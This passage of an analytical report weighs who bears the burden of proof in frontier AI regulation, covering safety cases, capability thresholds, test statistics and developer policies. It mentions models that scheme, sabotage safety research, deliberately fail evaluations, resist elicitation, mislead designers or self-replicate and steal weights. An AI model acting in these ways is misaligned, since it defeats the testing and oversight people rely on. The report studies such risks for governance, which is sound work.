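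He also calculated that, on optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of safety research. About five of those years would come from systems that made research ten times faster, and the company would first need a strong argument that those systems were not sabotaging the research. This is the same circularity that troubled Wasil's critic, except that here AI also does the studying.

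Greenblatt pointed out that a model may well be safe even if no one can show it. A developer might reasonably believe there was an 80 percent chance that its model was not scheming, and still have no way to become confident even if that belief was correct. A strict rule would therefore hold back some safe models, perhaps most of them. This is acceptable under the reasoning that Wasil gave in 2023, because delay is so much less harmful than catastrophe.

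The forecast is mainly about what companies will do voluntarily. Greenblatt expected that a company would probably keep going even if it thought it was causing a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe every year, because a pause long enough to fix the problem would make it uncompetitive. He often wouldn't want an unusually responsible company to pause alone, because it could use its powerful AI to reduce the danger from others. Neither reason applies in the same way to a law that binds every developer. He mostly set that possibility aside because he thought strong government action was unlikely in so short a time. If a government did adopt the rule, his estimates would be a reason to expect the pause to last for years.

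### Whether a regulator could judge the evidence

Nate Soares doubted the rule for nearly the opposite reason. In MIRI's 2023 essay, he considered requiring developers to show that they understand how their models work before they scale. He decided this was mostly not worth pursuing because a regulator would find it so hard to carry out. He didn't expect companies or governments to be able to evaluate progress in alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the aims its developers intend. He thought the goal should be an indefinite halt, and that governments should drop the requirement if it interfered with that.

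A halt is easier to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and monitor data centres, which Soares also wanted, without having to decide whether a proof of understanding is sound. Unlike the affirmative rule, a halt gives developers no way to scale by showing safety, though Soares saw only a faint hope that anyone would learn to align such systems in the coming decades. He also wanted independent actuaries to assess each company's risks, which seems to require expertise similar to that needed to judge such a proof. The two views are consistent if it is easier to see that a risk is high than to confirm that it is extremely low.

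An April 2026 review of a Google DeepMind safety case provides some evidence on this. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It reasoned that doing so would require a model to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes the review, in which six people each worked about a day a week for three months and had little contact with DeepMind.

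They found problems at every stage. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied a definition, which included any incident that cost more than $1 billion. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had to hide anything. (Their other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls short of their own $1 billion line.)

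The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly at the particular stealth tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that matters for safety, which is that the model lacked the stealth to cause harm in real use. They judged that behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision when nobody understands how the system works. They found DeepMind's argument unusually clear and attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind.

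If Soares meant that outsiders cannot spot a weak safety case, he was too pessimistic, because a small team did so in about four person-months, mostly from published documents. Recognising a strong case is harder. The reviewers left numerical estimates of how much the tests proved out of their main text because they thought any such estimate would be too subjective. A regulator applying a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 would need those estimates.

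### How close developers had come by late 2026

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four ways to argue that an AI will not cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, control measures are strong enough to stop it, it is trustworthy despite having the ability, or other AI systems that have earned trust assess it as safe. Published cases have relied mostly on the first two. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that even DeepMind's case belongs with the second, because it assumes that people are overseeing the model. According to the same paper, no known case shows that a model is safe regardless of setting because its aims are good. Such a case would be especially useful to a company that builds a product on someone else's model, which otherwise has to design and justify its own controls.

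*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that only a few developers have begun to use safety cases, and only for partial or specific risks. It warns that safety cases, which engineers designed for mature technologies, are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. An affirmative rule with eight categories would require a case for each, including economic shock and the concentration of power, for which it is unclear what a developer should test.

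Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to the required form. Its chapter on misalignment sets out eight claims, the evidence for them and the limits of that evidence, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. But it states the main claims in words rather than numbers. It says that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If such misalignment did exist, it says, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

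Suppose, for illustration, that those phrases mean a 10 percent chance, a 1 percent chance and a 60 percent chance, and that the three are independent. The chance of an unmitigated catastrophe along this path would then be about 1 in 2,500, or 40 times the ceiling in *Affirmative safety*. Anthropic may have had much smaller numbers in mind, but a regulator couldn't tell that from the words.

Anthropic's confidence has also declined as its models have improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from its models' misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. By August 2026 the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", one step higher, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The commentary also found Anthropic less sure of its "low" rating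 for automated AI research, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Developers can approach the ceilings only if safety research advances faster than capabilities, and by Anthropic's own ratings that did not happen in those ten months.

Outsiders have gained more access to the evidence, but it is still limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. METR had far more data when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,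 to avoid helping other developers. The scientists whose consensus the superintelligence statement requires could not see such evidence, although a regulator with the power to demand documents could.

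## Proposals that combine thresholds with a duty to show safety

An if-then commitment and a duty to show safety can use the same threshold. In 2023 Anthropic promised to take particular measures to secure the weights of any model that could survive and replicate on the internet. Clymer and colleagues turned that promise into the premise of a short argument: if a model cannot replicate on its own, or if its weights are secure and its developer monitors it well enough, then it is probably safe.

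As statements of fact, the promise "if the model can replicate, we secure it" and the premise "either the model cannot replicate or we secure it" are true in exactly the same cases. But a developer breaks the promise only if a model can replicate and is unprotected, while a developer who relies on the premise has to give reasons for believing it. If nobody knows whether an unprotected model can replicate, the developer is not known to have broken the promise, but it also has no argument for safety.

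On this view, every model needs a safety case, and the developer has to change its argument once a model crosses the threshold. Below the threshold, the developer argues that the model cannot cause the harm. Above it, the developer has to rely on safeguards or, as in the last stage of Hubinger's plan, on understanding the model.

### How an inability argument works

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and usually cover one application in one operating environment. Clymer and colleagues use the term "inability argument" for a more ambitious claim, that a model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. They compare such a model to a diamond thief who is an infant and cannot walk, so locking up the diamond makes no difference.

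*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Britain's AI Safety Institute, applies the idea to hacking. The template starts from the claim that a model lacks capabilities that would pose unacceptable cyber risks, and breaks that claim into parts small enough for evidence to support each one. The researchers thought developers who test for dangerous capabilities already rely on such an argument without stating it.

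The template has four main steps. One of Clymer and colleagues' examples, in which a model steals the weights of a more powerful AI, shows how they fit together:

1. **Risk model.** The developer describes how the harm could happen. In this case, the model breaks into a laboratory's servers through the network.
2. **Proxy task.** Testers cannot let the model attack a real laboratory, so they choose a harmless task that it would need to manage first, such as finding weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information.
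3. **Evaluation setting.** Testers decide what tools, prompts and extra training to give the model. Clymer and colleagues would train it on examples of people doing the task, to bring out any ability it has not shown.
4. **Result.** The model fails. The developer concludes that it could not break into the servers and therefore could not steal the weights.

The conclusion follows only if breaking in requires the proxy task. A model that persuades an employee to hand over a password does not need to find a flaw in the login system. The developer could add tests of persuasion and of other routes as people suggest them, but Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will inevitably miss some routes. The developer must therefore also argue that its red team is about as good at finding routes as real attackers or the model itself would be.

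They expected this claim to be difficult to justify, and it is probably the weakest part of the safety case. A developer can support it by identifying possible attackers and estimating their resources and motivation. But the model's test scores provide no evidence about routes the tests leave out, so Collman's worry about unknown dangers applies to the safety case too.

The training in the third step may also fail to reveal what a model can do. The model might be able to do the task in a way that none of the human examples show, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought researchers did not have a good understanding of when this method works.

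Even a correct finding can go out of date. A model that keeps learning after release might fill gaps in its knowledge of biological weapons from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Developers can watch for such changes and withdraw the model if necessary, but only if they still control its weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model to do new things.

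Clymer and colleagues' standard argument depends on six such claims all being true. If a developer were 95 percent sure of each, and its doubts were unrelated, it would be only about 74 percent sure of the whole argument. The chance of catastrophe could be lower than the remaining 26 percent, since a model may be harmless even if the argument is wrong. Even so, it is hard to get from reasonable confidence in each claim to the 0.1 percent limit on risk that the same paper gives as an example.

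A large margin of safety makes up for much of this. Testers can measure the margin by giving the model easier versions of a task. If the model fails even those, the developer can tolerate bigger errors elsewhere in the argument. Clymer and colleagues considered GPT-2, a language model from 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and hardly anyone would ask for a more careful argument about it.

The margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rated tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but weak in "scalability". For example, an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also be able to earn money and replicate online. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that developers would start with inability arguments but have to replace them once models crossed dangerous thresholds, when mistakes would also do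 more harm. This prediction has partly come true, as developers have relied increasingly on safeguards since 2025. They can still use inability arguments for weaker models, and for the dangerous things that even their best models cannot do.

People may also write a poor safety case because they already believe its conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found that the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which focus on what might go wrong.

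Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts argue that a model is dangerous, its developer argue that it is safe, and a regulator decide after considering both cases. Regulators would fund enough outside work to match the developer's effort on its safety case. This would help most with the weakest part of an inability argument, because it gives other people a reason to look for routes to harm that the developer's red team missed.

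### Thresholds that start the duty

Some proposals require little of developers until a model reaches a threshold, and then require them to show that it is safe. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on governments to prepare rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. It would also place the burden of proof on developers of frontier AI, who would have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Its reasons are that tests can easily miss problems and that governments might be too slow to build the expertise to do the testing themselves.

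In the version that *Science* published in May 2024, if-then commitments are a stopgap until regulations are ready. Companies would publish detailed commitments and let outsiders examine them. David Krueger co-wrote this article, *Affirmative safety*, and the paper on safety cases with Clymer, so the supporters of thresholds and the supporters of affirmative safety overlap.

The article is less clear about how far the burden of proof extends. A developer whose model has not reached one of the government's milestones could argue that the strict requirements do not yet apply. The article also recommends that governments be ready to halt development in response to worrying capabilities. This is an if-then commitment for the state, and it raises the same question about what happens when nobody has found anything worrying.

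In September 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers must demonstrate to their national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross certain red lines. The group had drawn up five at a meeting in Beijing earlier that year, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. No AI system should:

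- be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The Venice group proposed early-warning thresholds short of these red lines. A model below the early-warning thresholds would need only limited testing. For a more capable model, the developer would submit a quantitative safety case strong enough to convince the scientific community. The group thought testing could warn of danger but was too coarse to guarantee that an advanced model was safe.

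So the group relied on tests to find out how close a model was to a red line, but distrusted them once it was near one. This is consistent if it is easier to show that a model is far from a red line than to show that a model near one will not cross it. But deception, which is itself one of the red lines, makes the first task harder, because a model that could mislead its designers about its abilities might also appear to be below the early-warning threshold.

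The statement covers development as well as deployment, but a summary reprinted by IT-Online asks for safety cases only before deployment. That narrower requirement would not cover a model whose developer uses it internally to build the next one, which is the situation that most concerned Dario Amodei in November 2026.

### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government or licensed private testers could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help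 improve the next one. Finally, the law would set capability thresholds and block any model that passed one without matching gains in safety and security.

These principles set different defaults. Under the testing rule, a model presumably goes ahead if the testers find nothing wrong, which is much like the default the critics complained about. Under the last principle, a model above the threshold stays blocked until its developer has made the required gains.

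The waiting period, which Amodei recommends setting at 60 to 90 days, involves no burden of proof. A developer would have to wait however strong its evidence that the model was safe, and under this rule it could continue afterward even if it had learned nothing. The delay would give testers time to find problems, but another rule would have to cover cases where they need longer.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may still use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between this wait and the one Amodei recommended to competition and investor pressure. Amodei left open a longer wait and called the company's voluntary steps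 experiments, not permanent commitments.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes developers can build AI safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic would therefore continue unless it became convinced that safe AI is impossible, while an affirmative rule would require it to stop much earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but does not really argue, that careful work can make the risks acceptable.

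### OpenAI's rising limits

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve humanity's control over its future while continuing to build smarter AI.

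*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". This criticism goes too far, because any rule that requires a developer to show safety lets it continue once it has provided enough evidence. But until somebody has the authority to reject that evidence, each developer decides for itself when it has provided enough.

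To measure capability, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower scores.

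A general measure like this could catch dangerous models that a list of dangerous capabilities misses, provided the danger grows with general ability. A threshold for bioweapons, for example, misses a model that is dangerous in some other way. A general measure also doesn't require testers to find the right prompt or get the model to try.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the measure in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, but also published his company's scores and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a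 company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep increasing its model's abilities.

Kaplan's criticism is a serious problem for using perplexity as the only measure. A developer could combine perplexity with tests of what models can do, but someone would again have to decide which abilities matter.

Perplexity also doesn't fit the purpose of the first limit. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman want that limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Two models could predict text equally well even if one wrote out its reasoning and the other, like GPT-6 Astra, could do much of it silently. A limit based on monitoring might therefore be reached sooner than one based on perplexity.

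### What the proposals require below their thresholds

The proposals differ more in what they require below a threshold than above it.

| Proposal | What the developer must show, and to whom | If it shows nothing | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | That a catastrophe is unlikely, to a regulator or industry committee | The model has no safety case | It must still show that the model is incapable of the harm |
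| Bengio and colleagues | That its plans keep risks acceptable, to governments | By implication, it waits | Lighter requirements |
| IDAIS, Venice | That its systems will not cross red lines, to national authorities | It has not met the requirement; countries could restrict access to markets | Limited testing |
| Amodei | That safety and security have kept pace with capability, presumably to the government | The law blocks training or deployment | Risk assessments and testing for frontier companies |
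| Altman and Brockman | That it has sufficient safeguards; they name no judge | They name no penalty | No stated duty |

Clymer and colleagues' proposal comes closest to answering the critics, because it requires developers to argue that weak models are safe, as well as strong ones. The argument for a small model could be short. *Safety cases for frontier AI* allows arguments that compare a system with others, so a developer might only have to show that its model is no more capable than one people have used for years. The public would still have to trust whoever accepted that comparison, and the missed routes would remain a weakness, but nobody could treat a lack of evidence as an argument for safety.

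If a duty to show safety starts at a threshold, most of the objection still applies to models below it. Somebody still has to decide which models are below the threshold, as with the high-risk category in *Affirmative safety*. If the threshold is a capability, deciding that a model falls short of it requires an inability argument, even if nobody writes one down. A law could require strong proof of safety above the threshold and still let a developer avoid that requirement with a few weak tests. To prevent this, the law would have to make the developer show that its model is below the threshold, as Anthropic required of itself in 2024.

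Lawmakers can avoid some of this difficulty by using a threshold that is easier to measure. The European Union, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks, and the strictest part of its code of practice applies to these models. But better algorithms can make a model dangerous with less computing power, so the threshold becomes less protective unless somebody keeps lowering it.

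If Amodei's law applied only to companies near the frontier, it would have a similar problem. Suppose a model is just capable enough to trigger the law's duties today. In two years, a company could build an equally capable model and be so far behind the leaders that the law no longer applied to it. Exempting that company would be reasonable if society had built better defences by then, but the frontier can move even if it hasn't. A fixed threshold would still cover the company's model.

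Critics have much less to object to when the threshold is low enough. Hardly anyone wants a safety case for a spam filter, and exempting models far weaker than those already in wide use concedes little. But a low threshold would also cover many models whose developers cannot yet prove them safe, and would work like a ban on those models. People who disagree about how dangerous scaling is will therefore disagree about where to put the threshold, for much the same reasons they disagreed about the default. However, the Venice proposal and Amodei's would give public authorities a say in where to put it, while company policies leave that choice to the developer.

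Under successive thresholds like Altman and Brockman's, a developer that passed one limit could keep scaling until it reached the next, so its evidence of safety would have to remain valid until then. Its safeguards would have to work for the strongest model it might build before the next limit, as well as for the model it tested. If the limits are close together, each demonstration has to cover a smaller range of models.

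In passages that Mowshowitz quotes and strongly agrees with, Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. This existing duty would therefore apply both above and below any threshold. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, so a state could set a lower threshold. Liability gives a developer some reason to be careful with a model that no AI law covers. But a person who sues usually has to prove that the company was at fault, and can do so only after the harm. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no company able to pay or no one alive to sue.

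## Who prevails when tests cannot place a model above or below a threshold

A capability threshold is useful only if someone can tell which side of it a model is on. When tests cannot settle this, whether the developer may go ahead depends on who bears the burden of proof. Tests can be inconclusive even when the testers make no mistakes and the model performs at its full ability, because a limited number of trials provides limited information about a rare event.

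### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose a policy sets its threshold at a 0.1 percent success rate on some dangerous task, or one success per thousand attempts. If a model fails all 300 independent trials, its true success rate could still be well above the threshold. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt fails 300 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent. Higher values of *p* make 300 failures even less likely, so statisticians call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound. By the rule of three, this bound is roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a success. Here it is 3/300, or 1 percent, which is ten times the threshold.

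A model exactly at the threshold would fail all 300 trials 74 percent of the time, and a model at five times the threshold would do so 22 percent of the time. The testers therefore cannot tell whether this model has crossed it. What the developer does next depends on the rule it follows:

- If it stops only when tests show danger, it proceeds, because nobody has shown that the success rate is above 0.1 percent.
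- If it proceeds only when tests show safety, it waits, because the rate could be as high as 1 percent.
- If it applies stronger safeguards unless tests rule out a crossing, it proceeds with those safeguards.

Other results would lead to other decisions. In this table, "show" and "rule out" mean with 95 percent confidence.

| Result | Stop only if tests show danger | Proceed only if tests show safety | Apply safeguards unless tests rule out a crossing |
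|---|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 300 | Proceed | Wait | Proceed with safeguards |
| 2 successes in 300 | Stop | Wait | Proceed with safeguards |
| 0 successes in 3,000 | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed without extra safeguards |

Even zero successes in 300 trials would not be enough to show safety. A developer that had to show safety would therefore have to plan for about 3,000 trials. A developer that stops only when it finds evidence of danger benefits from testing less, because a model at five times the threshold would escape detection 56 percent of the time with 300 trials and 78 percent of the time with 50. Wasil made a similar point about poorly equipped auditors, but it holds even when the developer runs the tests itself.

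Requiring proof of safety leads to the opposite mistake. A model whose true success rate is 0.05 percent, half the threshold, has a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 trials. A single success raises the upper bound on its estimated rate to about 0.16 percent, so the developer would have to wait even though the model is below the threshold. To pass reliably, the model has to be far below the threshold, or the developer has to run many more trials.

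Applying safeguards by default makes both mistakes less harmful, as long as suitable safeguards exist. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not yet provide, the company would use quicker or simpler measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, restrict or withdraw the model. When no available safeguard is good enough, this rule has the same result as requiring proof of safety.

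### From a success rate to a risk of catastrophe

*Affirmative safety* suggested a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 for the gravest risks. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 trials with no successes to bring the upper bound on the success rate down to that ceiling. At $100 of computing per trial, the test would cost $30 million, and a single success would leave the bound above the ceiling. Nobody could run the test if each trial required a volunteer in a laboratory.

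Even 300,000 trials without a success would only bound a model's success rate on a single attempt at the test task, at about 1 in 100,000. The chance of a catastrophe could be higher than that because people may make many attempts. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 tries on average, and 100,000 people each try once, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The risk could also be much lower than the bound, since someone who gets good advice from a model still has to carry out the work. To estimate the risk from the success rate, a developer would still need the quantities that Campos found missing from RSPs, such as how many people would try.

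The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers' prompt fails to bring out what the model can do, all 300,000 trials repeat that mistake. A model can also fail on purpose in every trial.

### Safeguards as a precaution

In 2025 the leading developers mostly responded to inconclusive test results about biological weapons by adding safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May, although it said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun preparing the safeguards because it expected that models in the near future might need them. Karnofsky later explained that Anthropic activated the protections because it no longer felt able to make a good enough case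 that the risk was low.

Anthropic described the decision as proactive and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But under that policy, a model already counted as over a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. If Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4, its own rules required the decision. The difference matters for the burden of proof because a company need not repeat a voluntary precaution, but it must follow a rule until somebody changes it.

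The rule did not cover every new model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time as Opus 4 and kept it under the weaker ASL-2 standard. Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Opus 4 while it was unsure whether the model had passed the threshold, but reserved the right to remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model had not.

This was practical for Anthropic because the protections were narrow and still let it sell the model to ordinary customers. The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's tests, these appeared to make the model much harder to misuse while increasing computing only moderately. The company also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit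 on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are very large, this limit means a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be easier to catch.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but as a precaution it treated the agent as High and turned on the safeguards that go with that rating.

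These decisions are the best evidence against the charge that developers carry on as before unless someone proves danger, because both companies accepted some burden without such proof. But neither had to delay a model for long, so the decisions provide little evidence of what either would do if waiting were the only adequate response.

Outsiders may also have to trust that the safeguards work. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifier protections that it had previously missed. It then raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons for that period. Wherever the gap left the model unprotected, Anthropic was in effect proceeding without the safeguards while believing they were in place.

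Even after Anthropic treated Opus 4 as over the ASL-3 threshold and added safeguards, it still had to place the model below a higher threshold. It had to rule out that the model needed the stronger protections of ASL-4, which would be much harder to provide.

### The grey zone

When Karnofsky explained the rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2026, he called this kind of uncertainty the "grey zone". A company is in the grey zone when it can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot make a broadly compelling case that it is high. His example was the ASL-3 decision. More than nine months after that decision, and despite a great deal of work, including a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

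For a simple test, testers can calculate how wide the zone is. In the example with a threshold of 0.1 percent, zero or one success in 300 trials is inconclusive. In 3,000 trials, zero successes would show that the model was below the threshold, seven or more would show that it was above, and one to six would be inconclusive. The zone keeps narrowing as testers add trials. In biology, however, much of the doubt is about whether the test resembles the real task, and more trials of the same test do not reduce that doubt.

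A trial published the same month shows how little even an expensive experiment may resolve. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either help from AI models or only the internet. They attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (about 5 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (nearly 7 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant.

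With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with anything from AI lowering the completion rate by 9 percentage points to AI raising it by 6, which would nearly double it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 (success less likely with AI) to 2.6.

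A developer that stops only on evidence of danger could cite the lack of a significant difference and proceed, but one that has to show safety could not, because failing to detect an effect in a trial this small is weak evidence that there is none. The models were also out of date when the results appeared in February, since participants had used them in the summer of 2025 and developers had released much better ones in the meantime.

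Larger trials would help, but if a trial takes a year, the developer will usually have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. It then has to argue either that the old result applies to the new model or that the result does not matter. An inability argument is especially hard to apply to the new model, which is usually more capable. A finding that AI clearly helped would still apply quite well.

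METR's 2023 template for RSPs allowed a developer to keep scaling despite danger if its rivals would otherwise race ahead, provided it told its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who had worked on the template, came to think that the original plan for RSPs was based on an overestimate of how much capability tests would reveal. He had imagined a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to avoid imposing much risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. In practice, a company that cannot rule out a danger may have no evidence to show a sceptical official. He thought that if it paused and warned of danger at that point, it would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

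Karnofsky's account supports much of the critics' prediction that scaling would continue until somebody proved it dangerous. He expected a long period in which Anthropic could not show that risk was low and nobody could show that it was high, and he did not want the company to be required to stop during that time. He also thought RSP supporters had overestimated how willing policymakers were to "assume AI is dangerous until proven safe."

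He did not object to that attitude as a basis for law. If governments asked him what rules would keep the risk low, he would recommend something like drug regulation, with developers making the case that their risks are low. He opposed one company accepting this burden while its competitors did not. Critics and defenders agree about which default would be safest if it applied to everybody, but disagree about what a single developer should do until it does.

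The grey zone is a better argument against a company pausing alone than against it adding safeguards alone. Anthropic did not have to convince any official before it turned on its classifiers. But Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the expected security requirements for the next thresholds within about two years without pausing or slowing down to a similar degree. Those requirements included protecting the weights against state-backed thieves. Under a rule that required safeguards unless tests ruled out a crossing, an inconclusive result would therefore have meant waiting. He wrote that this put enormous pressure on the company to judge its models to be below the thresholds.

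### Judging AI research after the tests ran out

Anthropic faced this problem most directly with its threshold for automating AI research. Until February 2026, the lower of the threshold's two levels was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic tested its models on research and programming tasks, and argued from their failures that they were not close to this level. But when Claude Opus 4.6 was released that month, it had saturated most of these tests, scoring too close to the maximum for them to measure how capable it was.

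A model that saturates a test may still be unable to do real research, which takes much longer than a test task and has no answer key. But the developer can no longer cite failure on the test as evidence that the model is below the threshold. Under the rule it had adopted in 2024, Anthropic needed an affirmative case that its model was far enough from the threshold.

In the system card for Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

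The staff who use a model every day may well know more about its weaknesses than any test can show. But they work for the company whose product they are judging, and there were only 16 of them. Even if they had been a random sample of the company's researchers, up to 17 percent of all its researchers could have disagreed with them, using a 95 percent upper bound. That figure covers only what researchers believe, and they could all be wrong.

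There is good reason to doubt people's impressions of how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Afterwards they thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people have not necessarily become better at judging their own speed.

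METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied substantially on the survey and other evidence that was not public. METR considered the survey weak evidence and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. Sixteen researchers could be right that a model cannot replace any of them, even if it makes each of them several times as productive.

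Independent tests, including METR's, were also nearly saturated, and METR's had few very long tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the interval covered about two years of progress. If a company had set its threshold at 40 hours, METR could not have determined whether the model was above or below it.

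In its February rewrite, Anthropic replaced both levels with one threshold, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund point out that the company had previously defined its higher level this way. Anthropic no longer had to distinguish Opus 4.6 from an entry-level researcher, which had become very difficult. In April, Anthropic clarified the definition after readers had trouble with it.

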